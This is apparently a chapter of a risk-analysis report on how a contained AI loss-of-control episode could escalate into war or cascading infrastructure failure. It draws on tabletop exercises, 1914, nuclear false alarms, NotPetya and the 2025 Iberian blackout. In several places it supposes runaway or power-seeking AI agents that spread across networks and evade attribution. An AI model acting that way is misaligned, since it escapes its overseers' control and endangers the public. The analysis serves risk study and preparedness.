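Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that two exercises by the Institute for Security and Technology exposed a gap in how people understand the consequences of losing control of an AI system. They propose a scale of warning levels. The institute's *Q&A* (2026) puts the line between levels 3 and 4 roughly where people may no longer be able to reverse what is happening, which is close to the line between a contained episode and an uncontained one. The scale could help a government that already suspects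 an AI system, but it would be less useful to RAND's players in their first turn, when they did not know whether they were looking at an AI failure or an act of war.

### RAND's European exercises

RAND later used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had received funding from the players' own government. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download for free.

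These were cases of criminal misuse, so they aren't direct evidence about power-seeking. But they show what may happen when officials do know which AI model is involved. The officials still spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a crisis. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had already found no clear thresholds for declaring a loss-of-control emergency in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

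That hesitation might be dangerous if an AI agent was spreading, but it could also prevent a war. Ministers who can't agree on whether there is a crisis are unlikely to order a retaliatory strike. The three exercises also involved criminals and companies, with no obvious foreign enemy to strike. In RAND's American scenario, 26 people had died, so players had no doubt that there was a crisis and went straight to discussing whom to blame.

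The European officials also could not independently check what the developer told them about its model. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. This suggests that attribution could also fail if a state-backed company's AI agents killed people abroad, because its government might depend on the company to find out and would have a motive not to investigate thoroughly. The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with potential adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow for the crisis.

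### How much the exercise can prove

Robot Insurgency had only 50 players, with 11 to 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the same run. The other three runs had six officials among 39 players, and in one of those runs nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND has run larger exercises in the same series. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants on an accidentally released virus that AI had helped to create.

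Smith and colleagues do not count how many players favoured each response. RAND's analysts watched the discussions and later picked out the judgments that had mattered most from the notes. The report's statement that players regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war could refer to nearly everyone or to a few confident people whom nobody contradicted.

The researchers also wrote the scenario, and deliberately emphasised loss of control. The players knew that the exercise was about advanced AI, so a rogue agent would have occurred to them sooner than to officials facing a real attack. The exercise may therefore understate the danger of blaming a rival. It may also overstate that danger, because it is easy to recommend a forceful response when no one will carry it out. Nobody played China, so no one could deny responsibility, offer help or put Chinese forces on alert.

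But the game's biggest limitation is that RAND had prepared the second turn in advance, so nothing the players chose in the first could start a war. Whatever they chose, the culprit was identified after a week, and the United States and China were still at peace. RAND also does not report that any group recommended attacking China before the culprit was known.

The exercise is therefore decent evidence that American officials would want to confront China if they blamed it for such an attack, though this is unsurprising. It is more useful for showing that they would need China's help if they were wrong. It gives no estimate of how often they would be wrong or how often a confrontation would become a war. RAND says it may let players attribute the attack quickly in future runs. Comparing those runs with the first four could show how much difference quick attribution makes.

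### From mistaken blame to war

Put together, the exercises and the July incident suggest the following path from a contained episode to a war:

1. An AI agent kills people or does serious damage in one country, and nothing in its traces shows who was running it.
2. The country's leaders blame a rival, or think the rival's guilt likely enough to act on.
3. They fear another attack, so they retaliate or move their forces before the investigation is finished.
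4. The rival knows that it did nothing and sees an unprovoked attack. It defends itself, which the first country takes as proof of guilt.
5. Investigators trace the original attack to the agent, and engineers delete it. The war goes on, because both countries now have dead of their own to avenge and hostile forces at their borders.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps. The July incident matches the first step, except that it killed no one, and the discussions among RAND's players make the next two plausible. Neither the exercises nor the incident tested the fourth step, so evidence for it has to come from real crises between states and how many of them ended in war.

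The fifth step may be worse than it looks, because a government that has already retaliated has strong reasons to doubt the investigators. It would have to tell its citizens that it had attacked a nuclear power over a software failure, possibly in a program that one of its own companies had built. If the evidence was at all ambiguous, the government would find it easier to keep blaming the rival.

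## From incident to war: Sarajevo in 1914 and the nuclear false alarms

In the summer of 1914, an assassination in Sarajevo led to a world war within six weeks. Between 1979 and 1995, American and then Soviet and Russian warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack, and no war followed. A contained AI episode could likewise lead to war or pass without one.

### Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie. Police arrested Princip on the spot and nearly all his accomplices within days. The danger from the plotters was over, but the governments' reactions had barely begun:

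1. On 5 and 6 July Austria-Hungary, which blamed neighbouring Serbia, asked Germany for support in case Russia defended the Serbs. Germany promised it.
2. On 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that it had written to be unacceptable. Serbia agreed to most of the terms. The German emperor thought this was good enough, but his diplomats did not press Austria-Hungary to make peace.
3. On 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Two days later Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise.
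4. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France, Russia's ally, before the Russian army was ready, so every day of Russian mobilisation made waiting more costly. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August.
5. On 4 August German troops invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed, and Britain declared war.

The players in RAND's exercise most wanted to know who had attacked them. In 1914 everyone knew who had fired the shots, but governments disagreed about who had backed the gunman. Suspicion fell on the head of Serbian military intelligence, while Serbia's envoy in St Petersburg told the Russian press that Serbia was not to blame. Governments could also disagree about who was behind an AI episode, even if investigators traced the agent to a company within hours.

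Historians disagree about whether the assassination caused the war or merely gave governments a pretext for it. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders were willing to risk a European war to expand their power, which suggests that another crisis would have led to war too. John Zametica puts most of the blame on Austria-Hungary, whose leaders believed that only a successful war against Serbia could keep their empire a great power. Christopher Clark spreads responsibility more widely and treats the assassination as much more than a pretext, because it changed what Austrian leaders thought they had to do. The assassination also removed Franz Ferdinand, who had argued against war with Serbia.

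The dispute over whether war was inevitable affects how much harm one should attribute to a trigger. If a European war was coming anyway, the assassination mainly changed its date; otherwise, it was responsible for millions of deaths. The Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 passed without a general war, so war was probably not inevitable, but a similar murder in a calmer Europe would probably have led only to a trial.

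### The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that test software simulating such an attack had somehow fed into the live display. The National Security Archive later reported that the screens had shown 1,400 missiles. If the attack had been real, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

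*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Within a minute, officers noticed that satellites and radars were working normally but showed no missiles. They ruled the warning false in under six minutes according to Brown, or eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Either way, the check took about as long as the president would have had to decide.

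In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown wrote his account in the month of the false alarm, but he also wanted to reassure Carter.

In a more alarming story, an assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report an attack, then called back to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused another false alarm.

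The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the November alarm. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, an American defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations with the United States were terrible. Chatham House, a London policy institute, estimates that there were only 8 to 15 minutes to check the warning.

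Petrov thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false, but he reported it as false. Radar had not confirmed the launches, and he knew the satellites had gone into service too early. He also reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, as Forden, Podvig and Postol recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). They think the alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds above a missile base in Montana into the satellite's sensors.

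A more credulous officer in Petrov's place would have made nuclear war more likely, but would not necessarily have started it. Petrov could not launch missiles himself. His superiors would have passed a warning to the general staff, who would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. The Soviet Union is also thought to have planned to launch only once it was under attack.

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had written to Russia about the launch a month earlier, but the information never reached the radar operators.

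Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects reasons to doubt the popular account, in which President Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to launch, with his nuclear briefcase open in front of him. Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He says Russia's procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory, and that it would not have launched in response to one missile. Officers also tracked the rocket and saw within minutes that it was heading away from Russia.

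### Why the alarms passed

Governments had about a month to prevent war in 1914 and only minutes during the false alarms, so lack of time cannot fully explain why only the 1914 crisis led to war. One difference is that officers could check each alarm against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the rocket's path. Another is that once people realised there were no missiles, neither side had a grievance worth a war.

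If an AI agent killed people, the grievance would remain even after engineers had deleted the agent. In that respect the episode would be closer to Sarajevo than to the nuclear false alarms. But deaths do not always lead to war. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Soviet controllers had taken it for an American spy plane. All 269 people aboard died, including a member of the US Congress. President Reagan called it a massacre but did not go to war over it.

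The United States did not want to fight the Soviet Union in 1983, and both countries knew how destructive nuclear weapons would be, whereas Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia in 1914 and expected it to stay small. An AI episode would therefore be most dangerous if a government already wanted to use force against the country it blamed and thought it could do so without heavy losses.

### An escalation model

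Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model how smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could turn into wars between great powers. Their model multiplies four factors:

*P* = *R*(conflict) × *R*(involvement) × *R*(escalation) × (1 − *R*(de-escalation))

They define *P* as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller conflict. But since *R*(conflict) is the rate at which smaller conflicts occur, the product of the two is better read as the expected number of great-power wars per year. They assess only whether AI is likely to raise or lower each factor, and don't estimate its size.

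The model also fits contained AI episodes if one changes what the factors count. The values in this table are invented.

| Factor | Smaller conflicts | AI episodes | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Conflicts per year | Episodes per year that do serious damage across a border | 2 |
| Involvement | Share that draw in great powers on opposing sides | Share in which one great power blames another | 0.1 |
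| Escalation | Share of those with pressure to escalate | Share of those in which the accuser retaliates or moves its forces | 0.2 |
| Failure to de-escalate | Share of those that leaders fail to calm | The same | 0.05 |

Multiplying these gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002 wars per year, or about a 2 per cent chance of war over ten years. In this example, leaders defuse 95 per cent of the confrontations that reach the last stage. If AI lowered that share to 90 per cent, the risk of war would double.

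Using averages can also greatly understate the danger, because bad relations between two countries raise every factor after the first. Suppose relations are calm half the time, with values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 for involvement, escalation and failure to de-escalate, and tense the other half, with values of 0.18, 0.35 and 0.09. The averages are the same as in the table, but the expected number of wars rises from 0.002 to about 0.0057 per year, almost all of it from the tense periods. An episode that might be nearly harmless in a calm year could be very dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan.

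The main historical objection to the model is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. (American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, which was a war between great powers if China counts as one in 1950.) Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high and that leaders managed it, sometimes barely. They cite 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. In about 41 per cent of them, the commitment failed to prevent the adversary from escalating.

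They also point out that proxies can help keep the peace, because a great power can deny involvement and its rival can choose not to press the point. A runaway AI agent might offer a similar way out, because two governments that wanted to avoid war could agree to call an attack an accident, even if one privately doubted it.

### How little the record settles

Suppose there had been ten serious nuclear alarms, all independent and equally dangerous, and none had led to war. If *p* is the chance of war per alarm, the chance that all ten pass without war is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 26 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten alarms without war can't rule out a chance of war as high as one in four per alarm.

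Counting smaller alarms lowers the upper bound on the risk of nuclear war per alarm, but not on the number of wars expected over the same period. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in the United States between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Since none led to nuclear war, the upper bound falls to about 0.26 per cent per alarm. At 144 alarms a year, that risk would still mean a nuclear war roughly every three years. However many alarms are counted, eight years without a war are statistically compatible with an average of up to three wars every eight years.

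The true risk was probably much lower than these bounds, judging by the details of the alarms. In 1979, working satellites and radars contradicted the false display, and a president would still have had to order a launch. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, warns that American officers might have launched bombers or done something more dangerous if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been worse.

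Another objection is that nobody could have studied the alarms if one of them had led to a nuclear war that killed everyone. Historians will therefore find a record of escapes, however large the danger was. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. In the extreme case, the record of escapes would provide no evidence about the danger.

The objection is weaker if many people would survive. If a war would leave four people in ten alive, and each possible history is weighted by the number of people left to look back on it, the upper bound for ten alarms rises only modestly, from 26 to about 32 per cent. This weighting is disputed. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that such effects tend to depend on how the observer is selected.

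### What AI changes

The obvious worry is that AI could make a crisis escalate faster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other and escalate by accident, much as trading programs helped crash the American stock market for a few minutes in 2010. It also argues that the false alarm of 1983 could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control. The AI would have needed more authority than Petrov had.

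Automation doesn't have to make decisions faster. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating if a surprise attack killed the leadership. By some accounts, if it was switched on and sensed a nuclear explosion, it checked for contact with the general staff. If nobody ordered it to stop, it waited between 15 minutes and an hour before giving launch authority to officers in a bunker. A country that trusts such a system to work has less reason to launch on a mere warning, but its rivals may fear that the system will fail. In a survey in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), automated nuclear threats raised the perceived risk of a mistaken Russian launch by more than 13 percentage points. The survey measured public fear, which may be larger or smaller than the real danger.

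Bad information may be a greater danger than speed. During the false alarms, a few minutes were enough because officers had a second source they could trust. If an AI agent had broken into the network that carried both satellite and radar data, the two sources could have agreed and both been wrong. Forged recordings or orders could do similar damage in a slower crisis. If governments were already sabotaging each other's AI projects, they would find it harder to believe that an incident was an accident.

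AI could also improve these checks. A system that compared many sensors might recognise sunlight on clouds sooner than a tired officer, and better monitoring of AI agents could quickly show where an attack came from. Crisis communication could improve too, although past failures were often not technical. In November 1983 Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, might be cover for a real attack. The two superpowers had a hotline for such situations, but neither used it, according to Chatham House. If Norway's letter got stuck inside a Russian ministry, a faster channel would not have helped in that case either.

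Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI is somewhat likely to make proxy conflicts more dangerous, but that the increase may be small. That seems about right for AI episodes too. However, they credit Cold War leaders' success partly to having hours to decide, while officers dealt with the false alarms in minutes. Protecting independent sources of information may therefore matter more than slowing everything down.

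### Would a nuclear war be an existential catastrophe?

A war between great powers might stay conventional, and even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Many of the deaths from a nuclear war could come from hunger in countries that took no part in it. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities may send smoke into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The smoke would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail in the cold.

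ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report one team's estimates that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would kill more than 2 billion people and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Another team expects a milder outcome because much less soot would form and spread. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts direct deaths in the tens to hundreds of millions. It finds that damage to the ozone layer would add far fewer deaths from skin cancer, though more than 75,000 in some cases.

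Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university and civilian government scientists usually predict severe cooling, while scientists at American nuclear weapons laboratories usually doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interests play a part, but accepts that the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

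The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) leaves the dispute between the two camps open. It finds that uncertainty grows at each step from explosions to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, whereas many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands, so the National Academies consider today's plausible wars far smaller than those in the original nuclear winter research. They also conclude that nobody can yet precisely calculate the effects of any given war.

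Even if the estimate of 5 billion deaths is right, roughly 3 billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that extinction is much harder to bring about than the collapse of civilisation because people live in many places, some depend less on modern infrastructure, and survivors could adapt.

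But a permanent collapse or a lasting tyranny would also be existential, and there is much less evidence about how likely a nuclear war is to cause either. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* emphasises that the long-term effects of a war would depend partly on how farming and trade adapted. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out diets from foods that people could still produce in a severe case with 150 million tonnes of soot. It warns that the result also depends on how much industry, energy and international trade would survive.

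These studies make a permanent collapse seem less likely than the death toll alone might suggest, but they can't show what kind of government the survivors would live under. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also warn that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats.

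## Cascading failures: NotPetya and the large power blackouts

Damage to infrastructure could turn a contained AI episode into a catastrophe without any government deciding to fight, but only if the failure spread much further than the AI agent did. When OpenAI's agents overloaded a shared service in July 2026, the failure stayed inside one company. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and the 2025 Iberian blackout spread much further.

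### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russia's military intelligence service released NotPetya, a program that made a computer's files unreadable and copied itself to other machines. The hackers wanted to cripple Ukraine's critical infrastructure, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). The program displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way to recover the files.

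The attackers hid NotPetya in updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. In *NotPetya*, Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) report that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc to pay their taxes. So did the local offices of foreign companies. Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had the program on a computer in Odessa. Maersk's offices all shared one network with few internal barriers, and within minutes NotPetya was disabling computers at its ports around the world. Seventeen of Maersk's 76 ports could not load or unload ships.

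Maersk's IT staff had warned about the missing barriers and about servers so old that Microsoft no longer supported them. They had planned and budgeted a redesign, but nobody carried it out because it did not count towards the IT executives' pay.

Staff took about two hours to disconnect the whole network. This stopped the spread, but Maersk still had to rebuild what it had lost, including its domain controllers, the servers that determine which users can reach which systems. It had about 150, and each could restore the others. NotPetya wiped all but one, which survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken the local office offline. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and another flew it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but took nearly two months to recover fully.

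The 150 copies gave little protection because the same program could reach all of them. The American air defence officers of 1979 were in a better position because the test software that corrupted their screens had not affected the satellites and radars.

The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Crosignani and colleagues list eight large public companies that it hit directly, with combined losses of about $1.8 billion. They estimate that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, about four times as much. Most of the customers' losses fell on those who could not easily switch to another supplier. The study leaves out hospitals, government agencies, and firms in Ukraine and Russia, so it misses some of the worst-hit victims.

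But the study found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. If losses had kept growing fourfold at each step, the next round would have cost about $29 billion and the one after that more than $100 billion. Instead, affected firms used cash reserves and bank loans to maintain investment and employment until supplies returned. Many then found additional suppliers.

NotPetya is a useful comparison for a runaway AI agent because its makers did not control where it spread. It hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's own state companies. Unlike such an agent, NotPetya could not plan. An agent that could look for new ways in might have spread further, or reached the server in Ghana that held Maersk's last intact copy of its network directory. Barriers between internal systems would still have helped. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never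 fully integrated its systems.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without electricity. The Sun Malaysia reported that the chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said nothing in its findings pointed to a cyberattack. A panel of 49 experts investigated the causes for almost a year. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the outage the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

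Most European operators keep their 400-kilovolt (kV) lines between 380 and 420 kV. Voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. If the voltage still gets too high, equipment trips, or disconnects itself, to avoid damage.

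Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives most of the sequence:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22 there were two episodes in which power on the grid swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting Spanish exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose.
2. From 12:32:00 large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Under Spanish rules they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less and voltage rose further.
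3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Modern Power Systems puts the voltage on its high-voltage side at 417.9 kV, still inside the normal range.
4. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW tripped near Badajoz, and over the next two seconds 928 MW more tripped across several provinces.
5. From 12:33:19 the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe. The remaining links to France opened over the next five seconds.
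6. By 12:33:29 the blackout was complete, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. In 78 seconds the grid lost just over 2.5 gigawatts of generation, about a tenth of what Spain was consuming, and Spain then lost the rest of its power supply.

That morning's calculations had shown that the grid could survive the loss of any single component, but they did not cover many plants tripping for the same reason. Spain also allowed its lines to reach 435 kV, the highest voltage at which some power plants were required to stay connected, which left no safety margin. At least ten of the trips broke the rules, some because plants had set their protection to act too early. Voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal level for only 16 seconds, too short to count as a voltage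 violation on ENTSO-E's incident scale, which requires more than 30 seconds.

The emergency systems worked as designed, but they were not designed for this failure. They disconnect customers when there is too little generation, which does not lower excessive voltage and may raise it by reducing the load on the lines. Shunt reactors could have helped, but about 42 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and staff had to switch it on by hand and did not have time.

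France was almost untouched because the lines at the border tripped. Automatic disconnection thus helped bring down one grid and protected its neighbour.

Engineers restarted the grid with power from France and Morocco and with black starts, in which a power station starts without outside electricity and supplies a small isolated area, or island. Power Peak Digest reports that eight such islands were running in Spain by 15:30. Attempts failed in several other regions, including Galicia and Andalusia. Portugal had its transmission grid back by 00:22 and Spain by about 04:00. By 07:00 the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95 per cent of demand.

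An AI agent would therefore not need to seize most of a grid to cause a national blackout. A disturbance that would be harmless on most days could be enough if the grid were already weak. But the blackout ended within a day, even though nobody had seen one like it. The equipment had disconnected before the high voltage could destroy it, so engineers mostly had to reconnect it in the right order.

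### Two networks that need each other

Voice communication failures at power plants and local distribution companies slowed the restart. Power stations need communications to coordinate, and those systems run on electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this kind of mutual dependence.

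The model has two networks with the same number of nodes, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with one computer. Random links join the nodes within each network, with an average of *k* links per node. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

Suppose an accident destroys some power stations at random and leaves a share *p* working. The computers that depended on the destroyed stations fail. Their loss cuts other computers off from the main cluster, so those fail too, along with the power stations that depended on them. This continues until no more stations or computers fail.

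Let *S* be the share of nodes that still work at the end. A node has *k* links on average, of which *kS* lead to working nodes. In a random network the chance that none of its links do is exp(−*kS*), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − exp(−*kS*). Its partner must pass the same test, and the pair must also have survived the original accident, which has probability *p*. Multiplying these gives

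*S* = *p*(1 − exp(−*kS*))²

For a single network there is no partner to worry about, so the square disappears. A single network collapses when *p* falls to 1/*k*, whereas two coupled networks collapse at *p* = 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, the single network fails only after losing 75 per cent of its nodes, but the coupled system fails after losing about 39 per cent. Solving the two equations for *k* = 4 gives these results:

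| Nodes lost in the accident | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually. The coupled system also declines gradually at first, but at the threshold its working share drops from about 31 per cent to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, treats this sudden collapse as the main sign of how vulnerable interdependent systems are. An engineer who saw the coupled system survive a loss of 38 per cent would have little reason to suspect that losing one more percentage point would destroy it.

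Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with far more links than average, protect a single network against random failures but make coupled networks more fragile. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

The model treats grids as random graphs, but real lines mostly join nearby places, and engineers choose where to build them. It also assumes that any group of nodes cut off from the main cluster stops working, but Spain's black-start islands ran on their own for hours. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) studies a version in which such groups can survive. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) gives nodes several suppliers, which is closer to a hospital with a backup generator.

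Not every power station depends on an outside computer. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), found that weaker coupling can turn the sudden collapse into a gradual one. The model also leaves out operators, although in Spain they had too little time to affect the outcome before the grid went down.

These objections mostly suggest that the model is too pessimistic, but it can also be too optimistic. The Iberian grid collapsed after losing much less than 39 per cent of its generation, because the failure spread through voltage, which the model leaves out. A planner attacking the most important nodes would presumably also do more damage than a random accident. In the model a power cut can only make things worse, but sometimes it helps, as when the one in Ghana saved Maersk's data.

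So the figure of 39 per cent is not a sound basis for estimates about a real country. The more useful result is that a system can seem to work normally until it collapses, which would make it hard to tell how much damage an AI episode could do without causing a collapse.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large American organisations had serious outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, go through them:

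- On 11 November Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing over the summer.
- On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments.
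- On 17 November an internal update disrupted some of Apple's services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost the network that it uses for classified messages.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack. Microsoft said AI agents were not responsible for its outage. Most of the organisations named a separate fault, though these are their own accounts and some gave few details. A breach of an unclassified CIA system, reported later that month, was a cyberattack, but it was not clear who had carried it out. During an international crisis, officials might have suspected that the other failures were attacks too.

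AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. In October, security researchers with help from AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and organisations hurried to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems then failed to restart. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption, though sources said that intelligence work at the agency's Georgia site continued. It was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw that led the NSA to patch its systems, as *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) noted on the second day.

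Organisations have good reasons to install patches quickly. Hackers now use AI to work out which flaws a new patch fixes, so publishing the patch also helps them find victims who have not installed it. But an untested patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms reportedly avoid regular updates for this reason, even though NotPetya got in through computers that lacked them.

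If investigators found that an AI agent had got into one company through a flaw in common software, every other user of that software would want to patch it immediately. A mistake in the patch could then take down thousands of organisations that the agent had never touched. Backup systems would help little if they had received the same patch.

### What would make an outage catastrophic?

Outages like these fall far short of a global catastrophe. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson considers accidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, and judges that even the largest would fall well below a national or global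 catastrophe. He worries mainly that the harm from many such accidents could add up.

However, past cyberattacks may be a poor guide to the worst case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), another RAND paper, agrees that they have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Sulmeyer thinks the biggest reason is that sophisticated attacks need many experts, and he expects AI agents to remove much of that limit.

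An outage would have to cover much of the world and last for months to cause a global catastrophe. NotPetya spread easily across borders, but the computers it hit were usable again once staff had reinstalled their software. The Iberian blackout cut power to the whole peninsula but reached only a small part of France. An AI agent could cause a blackout that crossed borders as easily as NotPetya did if it got into control software that many countries' grids shared.

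How long a blackout lasted would depend mainly on physical damage. Large power transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to make, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). By comparison, Spain was without power for at most 16 hours. If many countries needed new transformers at once, the wait could be even longer, because the factories that make them also need electricity.

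A power-seeking agent would have a strong reason to avoid a worldwide blackout, since its own computers run on electricity. Such a blackout would more likely be an accident, or the result of people deliberately cutting off electricity to stop the agent.

Moersdorf and colleagues estimate what would happen to food production if the world lost its electricity. They consider several causes, including solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and coordinated cyberattacks on many grids. The study covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57 per cent of people's calories. The researchers divide the world's farmland into small cells and measure how yields today vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then reduce those inputs to what would be available without industry.

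In the first year, when farmers still have stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides to ration, yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, yields fall by 35 to 48 per cent. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose as much as 75 per cent. Most African countries would lose much less, because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

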